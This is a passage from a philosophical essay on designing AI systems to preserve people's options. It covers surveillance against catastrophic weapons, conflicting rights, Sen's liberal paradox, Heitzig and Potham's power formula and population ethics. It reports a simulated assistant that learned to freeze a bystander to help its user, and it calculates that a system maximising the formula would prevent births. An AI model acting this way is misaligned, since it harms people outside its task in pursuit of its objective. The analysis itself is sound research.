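A count of people's options would barely change, because someone wearing the tag could still visit the same places, take the same jobs and marry the same people. But some options exist only when nobody is watching, and Bostrom himself describes how people could lose them. Despotic governments could protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide in anonymity. People might become guarded and conventional because everything they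 did was on record. Most of this would fall on dissidents and minorities, so the ban would not be neutral in effect even if nearly everyone shared its purpose.

Countries would lose options too. Bostrom says that if one malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. The world would then have closed off the option of living under a constitution that guarantees privacy.

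He limits his argument to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. That limit is a rule about how to use the equipment, and a later government could change it. A bad ideology or faction might also take control of a world government and never allow any alternative. To include this danger in the model, suppose a perfect ban gives its enforcers a chance each year to seize permanent power, after which people have 32 options instead of 1,024, or 5 bits instead of 10. If the weapon's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, keeping the weapon scores better than the ban when the yearly chance of a seizure is above about 1 in 450.

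Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific threat before building a surveillance system could leave too little time, because the system would take many years to build and the warning could be as short as hours or days. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that even an unused system could make oppression more likely.

### Disputes about how vulnerable the world is

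If the world isn't vulnerable, this surveillance would not protect people from anything. In his similarly titled reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has not seen data showing that small groups have become able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computers. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy.

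His request for data is fair, because people often state the trend as if it were obvious. But a steady trend in the data would give little warning of a single surprising discovery. Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks people will probably find such recipes eventually under present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence would bring this closer. He offers this as an opinion, and says whether people share it seems to depend largely on their training.

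*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats the Panopticon as mostly a rhetorical device. It notes that Bostrom claims only to have found one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations, and it disputes even that claim.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression may create the people surveillance is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, though he also cites scholarship on the destructive ideologies of totalitarian regimes. If he is right, a ban on one weapon makes people more likely to use any other they can get. He recommends adding two measures to Bostrom's proposals, working against totalitarianism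 and mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them.

A map like that would help a system decide which options to close, but it would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

### Keeping the knowledge and guarding the means

A government that dismantles a bomb still knows how to build one. To close the option completely, it would have to remove that knowledge too, and most knowledge that can be used for harm has other uses. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen's examples include an experiment in which scientists accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, which raised the fear that a similar change could do the same to smallpox. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*,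 add that because it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, scientific progress is an acute problem even if most people use it well.

A system could follow roughly three policies. It could keep both the knowledge and the weapon open, close both, or leave the knowledge open and restrict the materials and equipment. Bostrom gives examples of the last policy. Governments could require researchers to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, and could check the backgrounds of people who work in some kinds of laboratory. Biologists could then do nearly all of what they do now, but people who experiment with biology at home would lose much more.

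Suppose some knowledge makes one weapon and 99 peaceful uses possible, in addition to 1,024 unrelated options. Let g be 0.99 and let the yearly risk be 1 in 1,000 if nobody restricts anything. The model then gives these scores:

| Policy | Options | Yearly risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything open | 1,124 | 1 in 1,000 | 922 |
| Close the knowledge and all its uses | 1,024 | 0 | 1,000 |
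| Guard the means, cutting the risk a hundredfold | 1,123 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,012 |
| Guard the means, halving the risk | 1,123 | 1 in 2,000 | 966 |

Guarding the means does best if the guards are effective. The third row leaves out the options that the guards' monitoring closes, but guarding still beats a total ban as long as monitoring closes no more than 91 options. If the guards only halve the risk, the ban does better. The ban's score is too high, though, because it assumes that people forget the knowledge and never rediscover it. Bostrom's thought experiment about physics students suggests that people would rediscover it fairly soon.

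How well guarding works depends mainly on physical facts, such as how rare the materials are. Enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find, while anyone could get the glass and batteries for the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines. That is why he thinks it would be sensible to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could make the plants smaller and harder to find.

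Restricting access to the means of catastrophe also gives power to whoever controls that access. If five companies make all synthetic DNA, they can refuse to supply a researcher whose work they dislike for reasons unrelated to safety. The system would need rules about what they may refuse, and people would argue about those rules as they do about other regulations.

A weapon can also become less dangerous without anyone closing the option to build it. Nielsen points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the defences arrive first. When this is possible, it is the best outcome for option preservation, since people keep both the knowledge and their safety. But Nielsen also describes "dominant"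 recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. He thinks the only protection against those may be to stop the research that leads to them. Bostrom warns against extending this to all research, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Whether anybody values the option

Some people value the ability to kill millions, so a system that weights options by how much people value them cannot close this one without loss. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Nine countries own nuclear weapons and have spent heavily to keep them. Many of their citizens value having the bomb and hope that nobody will ever use it.

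Under a better version of the argument, the option of committing mass murder gets almost no weight because so few people want it. But if one person in a million wants it, that is about 8,000 people, and many small religions have fewer members. If the weights depend only on numbers, those religions get no more weight than the would-be murderers. To protect the religions and stop the murderers, the system has to consider what each group wants to do.

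Some people also think that the freedom to do evil has value even for those who never use it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu imagined a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when someone is about to decide on an atrocity such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind without noticing the intervention. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say that a man who decides for his own reasons not to kill still decides freely, even though the machine would otherwise have stopped him. They compare him to someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked.

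Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose something without ever noticing. Suppose a government secretly cancels your passport and you never try to travel, or a dying patient saves painkillers so that he can end his life and a machine swaps them for sugar pills. The patient loses a choice that mattered to him, even if he never reaches for the pills. Weisbrod made the same point about people who never visit the sequoias, and it is convincing. But Harris's examples are about travelling and ending one's own life. They give much less support to the idea that a man who keeps a deadly virus in his freezer suffers a loss worth counting when somebody swaps it for water.

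Harris's further reason concerns what he calls the "freedom to fall". *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* explains that he thinks both autonomy and virtue require the possibility of choosing wrongly, but adds that he often seems inconsistent about why this freedom matters. Religious believers have used a related argument, the free-will defence, for centuries. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* describes it as the claim that a good God allows evil because the freedom to do evil is worth more than the harm it causes. People who accept this defence have a principled reason to object to a system that closes such options for everyone.

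The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reports a similar division among philosophers. DeGrazia thinks that people shouldn't exaggerate the value of freedom and that moral behaviour matters a great deal no matter how free it is. Bronstein doubts that moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

Persson and Savulescu defend the God Machine with a judgement about value and don't claim neutrality. They agree that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, but argue that the good of being free to commit atrocities is vanishingly small compared with the harm to victims. Nearly all the world's moral traditions would accept this judgement for clear cases. A system that closed only the option to commit atrocities would rest on very broad agreement, which is weaker than neutrality but may be enough for the purpose.

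Borderline cases are harder, and Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could decide most of them. Some acts, including killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented, would be on a permanent black list, others would be on a permanent white list, and the machine would stop the assembly's members from changing either list. Harris doubts that a machine able to think for itself would keep to its programme, and imagines one that makes all future children blind because beauty leads to temptation. Even if the machine did exactly what its designers intended, they would have to decide whom the black list protects. Many people believe that abortion kills an innocent person who has not consented, and many others deny it. If the designers wrote either view into a permanent list, they would close the question for everyone who disagreed.

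## When one person's options close another's

Murder closes every option its victim had, but much milder acts also close other people's options, as when a farmer fences a field and walkers lose a path. A system that tries to preserve many people's options therefore has to decide whose to preserve when it can't preserve them all.

### Land, rank, office and shared projects

Two families can't both build a house on the same plot. Advanced AI might make most manufactured goods so plentiful that nobody competes for them, but it couldn't duplicate the hilltop in Jerusalem that Jews and Muslims both hold sacred.

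Abundance doesn't help with positional goods either. The economist Fred Hirsch used this term for goods whose worth to one person depends on how few others have them. A place at the most selective school in the country is an example, since the school would stop being selective if it admitted everyone. Public offices are similar, since only one person in a town can be mayor at a time, even if every adult may stand for the office.

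Groups also have projects that can't coexist. Suppose some residents of a valley want it free of engines every Saturday for religious reasons, and others want a road through it. Formulas that score each person separately have trouble recording such projects, because no resident can bring about a quiet valley alone. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the system also scores groups' power to attain goals together. Designers would then have to choose which groups count, since even 30 residents can form more than a billion groups.

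### Rights that can all be exercised together

One way to avoid conflict would be to protect only options that everyone can use at the same time. Hillel Steiner proposed a test of this kind for rights, calling a set of rights "compossible" if everyone could exercise all of their rights without preventing anyone else from doing so. If one group has a right to hold a rally in the square at noon on Sunday and another has a right to hold a procession there at the same time, their rights fail the test. Steiner argued that rights are guaranteed to pass only if they work like property, with each person controlling separate physical things, places and times.

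Very different arrangements of rights are compossible, however. The rights in a valley fit together equally well whether one family owns every field or the land is split into equal plots. Steiner thinks that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources, but he needs a further moral argument for that, because compossibility alone doesn't favour equal plots over a single owner.

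The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained why property can't be a neutral starting point. If you own a large garden, you are free to pitch a tent in it and I am not, because you can call the police to remove me. The law that protects your garden interferes with me, even though people often describe it as leaving you alone. A system that counts existing property as freedom and every change to it as a loss of freedom is therefore not neutral, though Cohen's point doesn't show that private property is wrong.

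Cohen also imagined neighbours who own different household tools. Under ordinary property law, neither may take the other's drill, even when it is unused. Under a sharing rule, each may borrow whatever the other isn't using. Suppose each neighbour owns four tools, is equally likely to need any one of the eight, and has first claim on their own. With private tools, each has 2 bits of power under Heitzig and Potham's formula. With sharing, each can still always use their own four and finds any given one of the other four free seven times in eight. This raises each neighbour's power to 2.82 bits when ζ, the parameter that rewards reliability, is 2.

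Both neighbours gain under the formula, but the sharing rule takes away their option to refuse. A man who keeps his late father's chisels and wants nobody to touch them loses something under this rule, but the formula counts his loss only if its designers put "nobody touches my chisels" on the list of goals.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that protecting private choices can conflict with giving people what they all want. He set three conditions for any rule that uses people's preferences to decide which outcomes are better for society:

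- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever preferences people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have some personal matter, a choice between two outcomes, on which the rule follows their preference whatever others want.

No rule meets all three conditions and always leaves a best outcome to choose. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

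1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle it ranks higher.

Each outcome loses to another, so the rule can't pick a best one.

A system that protects each man's choice over his own reading produces the outcome "Lewd reads", which both men like less than "Prude reads". So two people with opposite values agree that the system should set their options aside, even though option preservation is supposed to suit people with very different values.

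The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that people can escape the paradox by trading their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would get the outcome they prefer. But a system that enforced such promises would close options at people's own request, so it would need a rule about which promises to enforce. Another reply is to ignore "nosy" preferences, those about other people's private lives. This removes the paradox, but somebody has to decide which preferences are nosy. People who oppose abortion or meat-eating don't think they are being nosy, because they believe somebody else is being harmed.

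The same difficulty arises in Heitzig and Potham's formula, because a goal there can be any set of states of the world, including states of other people's lives. Take Alice and Bob, the neighbours in Gibbard's example about paint. Alice's house can be blue or red and Bob's green or yellow, and each of them has four possible goals, one for each colour of each house. If they each paint their own house, Alice can guarantee either colour for her own house and attains each of her goals for Bob's house half the time. With ζ = 2, her sum is 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, which is 1.32 bits. Now suppose a law lets everyone choose the colour of their neighbour's house instead of their own. Alice can then guarantee either colour for Bob's house and attains each of her goals for her own house half the time. She and Bob still have 1.32 bits each, so the formula rates the two arrangements as equally good.

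Designers can fix this by leaving the neighbour's house off each list. Choosing the colour of one's own house is then worth 1 bit, and having the neighbour choose it gives −1 bit. The fix builds in the judgement that a house's colour is its owner's business. Most people would agree, but some towns require every house to be white, and residents who like the look support the rule.

### Menus that depend on everyone else's choices

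Most measures in the literature treat a person's menu as something they face alone. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argued that this can't work in a society. He counts Pattanaik and Xu, along with Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, among the economists who use a separate menu for each person. In his example, a man relaxes by walking in the forest every weekend. A new law lets his neighbours hunt there, and he stays at home for fear of being shot. His menu has lost no options, since he may still walk in the forest, but the walk could now get him shot, and he would reasonably say that he is less free.

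Giving some people more options can also help others. If a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets doctors practise modern medicine as well, patients may live longer, even though the law has added options only for doctors.

An economist might try to keep each person's menu separate by describing options more fully, so that "a walk with hunters about" and "a walk without hunters" are two options. Bervoets points out that the walker would then appear to choose between them, as though he could decide what his neighbours do.

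Bervoets proposes using game forms instead. A game form lists the people, the actions open to each of them, and the outcome of every combination of actions, but leaves out what other people want. He considers two rules for comparing whole game forms by the freedom they give one person. The Max rule uses the best outcome the person could end up with if others act as that person would like. The MaxMin rule uses the best outcome the person can guarantee, whatever others do.

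He illustrates them with two towns. The only restaurant in one town bans smoking, and the only restaurant in the other has a smoking area. A non-smoker likes it when other diners can smoke a little, but he hates a room full of smoke. Under the Max rule, the town with the smoking area gives him more freedom, because the best case there is better. Under MaxMin, the town with the ban gives him more, because nobody can fill the room with smoke.

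Bervoets proved that each rule follows from four axioms. The two sets differ mainly in that Max requires other people's extra options never to reduce a person's freedom, while MaxMin requires them never to increase it. He admits that both are too extreme, and gives the example of freedom of speech, which other people can use to share ideas or to insult. Both rules also use the person's preferences, and neither covers cases where one person's action changes which actions another person can take. For example, a surgeon may restore a man's ability to walk, or a dangerous driver may take it away.

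Heitzig and Potham's formula lies between the two rules because it averages other people's behaviour over all their possible goals. Cohen's example of ten prisoners in a locked room shows what difference this makes. The room has a single heavy key. Any prisoner could pick it up and leave, but the jailer would then lock the door for good. Each prisoner is free to leave if nobody else tries to. But at most one can leave, so Cohen calls them collectively unfree.

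If we score each prisoner's menu separately, everyone has two options, leaving or staying, and so 1 bit of power. Suppose instead that the system thinks each of the others is as likely to want to leave as to stay, and that everyone who tries for the key has an equal chance of getting it. A prisoner who wants to leave then succeeds about one time in five, and each prisoner's power falls to 0.06 bits. This is a much better measure than scoring the menus separately. But if the system thought the other nine were happy to stay, each prisoner's power would go back to 1 bit, so the measure depends on the system's guess about what the prisoners want.

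The formula also omits some of the ways people affect one another. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power. The formula therefore gives no special treatment to an employer who can dismiss a hundred workers, even though such influence is a large part of what most people mean by power.

### Turning many scores into one

Once each person has a score, the system needs an aggregation rule to combine them. The simplest is to add up everyone's bits. Another is to help the person with the least power first, and to consider others only when that person's score is the same either way. Heitzig and Potham use

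P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all the people, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number. For a person who can be sure of attaining any one of m goals and no others, the term in the sum is 1/m^ξ. A smaller sum gives a higher P, so each person's term works like a penalty for being powerless. With ξ = 1, someone with one option adds 1, someone with two adds ½, and someone with a thousand adds 0.001.

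They derive the formula from these conditions, among others:

- Only individuals' power counts, and it makes no difference who has it.
- More power for anyone raises the score, and people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which of the two ranks higher.
- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- Delaying everybody's goals equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher.
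- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score. (They could instead assume that some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.)

These conditions are easier to recognise as value judgements than those behind counting. Under the rule that it doesn't matter who has power, a convicted murderer's options count as much as a nurse's. The rule about moving power downwards conflicts with any tradition in which elders, experts or clergy are supposed to have more power.

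Their Corollary 4.1 states how strongly the formula protects a person's last choice. Suppose one person and k others each have 1 bit, and the system could take away the one person's last choice to give the others more. Before the change, the k + 1 people add (k + 1)/2^ξ to the sum. Afterwards, the person who lost the choice adds 1, and the others add something above zero however much they gain. If k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, the k + 1 people added at most 1 before the change, so the change can't lower the sum and no gain to the others can make up for the loss.

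With ξ = 1, a gain to one other person can't make up for the loss. Two people with 1 bit each add up to ½ + ½ = 1, and after the change the loser alone adds 1, so the sum can't fall, and a lower sum is better. With two others, the sum starts at 1.5 and becomes 1 + 2/m, where m is the number of options each of them now has. The trade scores better once m is above 4, which means more than 2 bits each. With ξ = 2, gains to three others can't make up for the loss, but gains to four can if each ends up with more than 2 bits.

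The table shows which trades each rule accepts.

| Change in power | Sum of bits | Least powerful first | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person falls from 1 bit to 0, one other rises from 1 to 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| One person falls from 1 bit to 0, two others rise from 1 to 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One person falls from 1 bit to 0, four others rise from 1 to 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
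| One person falls from 10 bits to 8, one other rises from 1 to 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximizing a plain sum of people's power would mean taking away someone's last choice whenever doing so gave one other person more than 1 bit. As ξ approaches zero, P ranks situations as the sum does, and as ξ grows very large, it ranks them by the rule that puts the least powerful first. Choosing ξ therefore means taking a position in an old argument over how much one person's loss matters compared with many others' gains. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, but they defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, a few choices that belong to each person whatever others want.

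Setting ξ = 1 isn't extreme enough to ensure that nobody loses their last choice for the benefit of others, because it fails as soon as there are two others. To rule out that trade in a world of 8 billion people, even if everyone else had only 1 bit and could gain without limit, ξ would have to be about 33. But at that value, raising one person from 0 bits to 0.01 would count for more than any gain, however large, to 1.7 billion people with 1 bit each. So the formula can't both firmly protect individuals and sensibly weigh small gains against large ones. Designers could add a separate rule that the system may never take a person's last choice, but they would then have to decide which choices the rule covers.

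The trades look more reasonable when people have many options. Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate that with ξ = 1, the system can take one option from a person who has many if it gives two to someone who has equally many, or five to someone who has twice as many.

How finely the model divides options also affects who gets priority. If it counts a thousand colours of bus as separate options for one village but lists a single bus for another, the first village's losses hardly count.

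The order in which scores are combined also matters. Suppose two families compete to run a town, and each decade the ruling family has 2 bits of power and the other has 0. Heitzig and Potham's formula combines people's scores at each moment before it combines moments. Each decade has one 2 and one 0 whoever rules, so the formula rates one family ruling for two decades the same as each ruling for one. They also describe an alternative that scores each person's whole life first, which rates taking turns higher when ξ = 2 and there is no discounting. They give four mostly practical reasons for their order, including that it makes the system easier to train.

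### Experiments with a bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests what happens when an assistant increases one person's empowerment while someone else is present. The tests take place in simulated 5-by-5 grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to goals that keep moving to new squares, and boxes can block their way. One version of the assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, and another worked out the user's goal and helped with it. Neither took the bystander into account.

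The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less influence over where they would be three steps later than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
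| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Each figure has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points, and the differences between the columns in the first two rows could be chance. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowering assistant calculated the user's influence by assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had less reason to stop them. This designer's assumption seems to have protected the bystander by accident.

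In some layouts where the assistant could move any box, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never needed that square. The paper counts this as disempowerment by omission because the bystander did worse than with an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with having no assistant at all, the bystander lost nothing.

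The comparison may also explain part of the 27%. A random assistant that can freeze people will presumably freeze the bystander sometimes, so it sets a lower standard to beat. The percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The people were simulated and never adapted to the assistant, and the program that generated the layouts placed boxes around the user at the start, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office or a hospital. They do show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without any instruction to do so, and that the choice of objective changes how often this happens.

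The researchers then tested an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment, on 110 layouts where people needed a key to reach their goals. An assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more. The sum weighted the two people equally, and the paper says there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

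*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes methods for simulated groups in which each agent maximises either its own empowerment or that of one other agent. In the second case, the researchers have to specify the other agent because, as with a single assistant, the calculation doesn't determine who should benefit.

Nobody seems to have tested the formula P on several people yet. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation had one person behind a locked door and a robot that didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. That is a good result for helping one person, but a simulation with only one person can't test the aggregation rule.

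### Equal in what, and from what starting point?

Dividing one thing equally usually leaves people with unequal shares of something else. This complicates a common reply to these worries, that the system should give everyone an equal share. The reply is attractive because nobody has to show that they deserve more than anyone else.

Heitzig and Potham show that if a system divides a fixed amount of money or other resources between two people who turn resources into power in the same way, it will generally divide them equally, unless power rises so steeply with resources that the system does better by concentrating them. But people differ in how much power they get from the same resources. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have to spend much more to get around the same city. Suppose that Ann gets one option for each unit of resources, Ben gets one for every four units, and the system has 120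 units to share out.

| Rule | Units for Ann | Units for Ben | Ann's options | Ben's options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most options in total | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Largest sum of bits | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| P with ξ = 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Equal options | 24 | 96 | 24 | 24 |

The second rule gives people equal resources and the fourth gives them equal options, and supporters of either could call it the neutral default. The choice between them reflects one of the main disagreements in political philosophy, which is whether justice concerns resources or, as Sen and others hold, what people are able to do with them.

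A system also has to choose a baseline to compare the shares with. Suppose one family in a valley has 1,024 options and each of 100 tenants has 2, and a land reform would give all 101 households 16 options each. With ξ = 1, the reform would reduce the sum inside P from 50 to 6.3, so a system that maximises P would carry it out. A system that may never reduce anyone's power below its present level would block it, because the family would lose 6 bits. Both systems could describe themselves as preserving people's options, but the first uses equality as its baseline and the second uses present holdings. Cohen's argument about the garden applies to both, since any set of property rules restricts somebody.

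Heitzig and Potham suggest a version of the second approach, in which P limits a system that has other tasks. The system could act only if people's long-term power stayed at least as high as it would if present levels continued. But this limit applies to the total, so the system could still take options from one person to give more to others. They expect a system that maximises their measure to redistribute power between people, and they say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, because it would happen only when total power went up.

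Equal shares are easiest to defend for things that nobody owns yet, such as the resources of other planets, because dividing them takes away no one's property. But the people who pay to develop those resources may think they have earned more than an equal share. And if a system divides space equally among everyone alive on one day, people born the next day get nothing.

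## Whose options count

Every rule for combining people's scores needs a list of people. Heitzig and Potham take the set of humans as given. Their 2026 paper concedes that in very large settings, issues with identifying who counts as human and with population ethics (which compares futures that contain different people, or different numbers of people) "are likely to arise". A year earlier, they had written only that such issues "might arise, just like with any other alignment approach".

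They can arise in a single household, too. Suppose a couple have 10 bits of power each, so each can be sure of attaining any one of 1,024 goals, and a system scores the household with the formula P and ξ = 1. They would like a child, who will be able to attain the same goals but only after twenty years. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year and ζ = 2, the newborn has about 3.9 bits, and her birth lowers the household's score from 9 to 3.9. Even once she grows up and has 10 bits, the score will be only 8.4. If the system instead closed the option of having a child, each parent would lose one goal out of 1,024 and the score would stay almost exactly 9. A system that maximised this score would therefore prevent the birth if it could.

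### One more person

The table shows how four kinds of score change when one person joins a community of 1,000 people who have 10 bits each.

| Rule | Before | Newcomer with 10 bits | Newcomer with 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 10,000 | 10,010 | 10,002 |
| Average bits | 10 | 10 | 9.992 |
| Bits of the least powerful person | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| P with ξ = 1 | 0.034 | 0.033 | −0.295 |

Adding a person with at least two options raises the sum. By this rule, 10,001 people with two options each are better than 1,000 people with 1,024 options each. This is a version of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members live very well. *The Nonidentity Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the repugnant conclusion follows from the total view, the view that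 we should make everyone's combined wellbeing as large as possible. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, and others reply that almost every credible theory implies something like it.

The total view does explain why extinction would be so bad. According to *Population Ethics*, its most important practical implication is that the long-term flourishing of civilisation matters enormously, because so many people could live in the future. A sum of bits similarly counts extinction as the loss of every future option holder, as well as of the options of people now alive.

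P has the opposite tendency. Each person adds a positive amount to the sum inside the formula, and a larger sum means a lower score. A newcomer therefore lowers P unless others gain from their arrival. With ξ = 1, halving the population while the remaining people keep the same power raises P by 1 bit, as does doubling everybody's options. The earlier remedy for a model that preferred extinction was to keep counting the dead. Everybody who is born will die, and each dead person adds far more to the sum than a living one, so this remedy gives the system an even stronger reason to prevent births.

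Designers could set a threshold, so that a new person raises the score only if they have more than, say, 4 bits of choice. They would then have to decide how much choice makes a life worth starting. The parents of a severely disabled child, or a monk, might object to any answer.

A simple rule that new people are neither a gain nor a loss would give the system no reason to prefer that a child be born with more options. If a birth with 2 bits (4 options) and a birth with 10 bits (1,024 options) each leave the future exactly as good as no birth, then the two births are equally good. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people, and many people agree. The Stanford entry reports that John Broome thinks a simple version of this idea is clearly false.

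A new person can also change other people's options, for example by giving a village's only chess player an opponent or by taking the last space where a family on a crowded island could have had a garden. If a system measured only which futures humanity as a whole could reach, one more ordinary person would make almost no difference, because others could already do nearly everything she could do. If it instead added up each person's options in bits, she would add 10 bits. Designers can use either measure, but the choice affects whether a world of 10 billion people counts as better than an equally free world of 1 billion.

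The system can't avoid the issue by leaving population alone. The Economist points out that almost every big economic policy is in effect a population policy, because it changes the prospects of people who might have children. It cites a study that found that raising unemployment in Europe by ten percentage points would reduce the number of children per 100 women by nine. An AI that managed housing or jobs would also affect how many children people have, whether or not its designers had thought about it.

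### People who owe their existence to the choice

Suppose a country drains an underground lake that took thousands of years to fill. Farmers do a little better for two centuries, and after that the land supports far fewer ways of life. This is close to Parfit's example of a community that uses up its resources. It seems obvious that draining the lake wrongs the people who live later.

But it is hard to say whom draining the lake wrongs. A person comes from one particular egg and sperm, and conceiving even a second later would probably have led to a different child. A policy on water changes where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive. After two centuries, probably nobody then alive would have existed if the country had saved the lake. If their lives are worth living, draining it has not made any of them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It conflicts with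 an idea he described as "what is bad must be bad for someone".

Many natural rules for option preservation compare people's options with those the same people would otherwise have had. For example, a system might follow a rule never to leave anyone with fewer options than they would have had without its actions. This protects people now alive, but it gives almost no protection to people born more than a few decades from now. A powerful system's policies would affect who is born, and the rule cannot protect people who would not otherwise have existed, because there is nothing to compare their options with. The system could therefore follow the rule and still drain a lake that later generations would need.

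Philosophers have proposed several ways out, and designers could turn some of them into rules:

- They could compare whoever lives in 2300 under one policy with whoever lives then under the other. This works well if both groups are the same size. If they are not, the designers have to choose between a sum, an average and the other rules in the table.
- They could hold that a choice can wrong someone without making them worse off. A rule might say that everyone who ever lives is owed a certain minimum of options, and that leaving them with less is wrong even if they would not otherwise exist. The designers would have to set the minimum.
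- They could accept that draining the lake is not wrong. A few philosophers take this view, though most think it can't be right.

Some philosophers instead look at the motives and character of whoever makes the choice, which is of little use to a system that needs to score outcomes. The Stanford entry calls the questions "still unsettled". Still, people with very different values want their descendants to have choices, so they might widely support preserving a minimum set of options, though for different reasons.

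### Binding the living

Keeping options open for descendants can take options away from people alive now. Suppose 900 people in a valley speak a language that nobody else knows. Most parents want to raise their children in the national language so that the children can find work. If they do, nobody will grow up speaking the old language again. The system can easily make recordings, and scholars may be able to learn from them, but future children will have the option of growing up with the language only if some families keep using it at home.

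Over the next thirty generations the valley might have 27,000 inhabitants. If the system counts each of them equally and doesn't discount the future, one extra option for each of them easily outweighs one lost option for each of the 900. The same arithmetic applies to anything the living would like to use up, finish or abandon, and the descendants can't release anyone from the obligation because nobody can ask them. (A less patient system would give their options less weight.)

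People sometimes accept such limits, for example by protecting old buildings or making a constitution hard to amend. They can usually change their minds later, though, and a superintelligence that enforced the claims of future people might not let them. One reasonable compromise would be to protect descendants from permanently losing options only when this places little burden on the living. That would allow the recordings but not compulsory lessons. Somebody would have to decide how much burden is acceptable, and traditionalists would probably set a higher limit than the parents in the valley.

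Counting descendants' options can also affect whether people have children, since only people who have been born can have options in 2300. A system that maximised a sum of bits would have a reason to push people to have more children, and one that maximised P would have a reason to stop them. To leave parents free to choose, designers would need a separate rule against influencing this choice to raise either measure.

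### Animals

If an AI system preserves only humans' options, animals matter only as far as they affect those options. The system would have reason to expand battery farming if cheap eggs let people do more, and to protect tigers only as far as people have goals that involve them.

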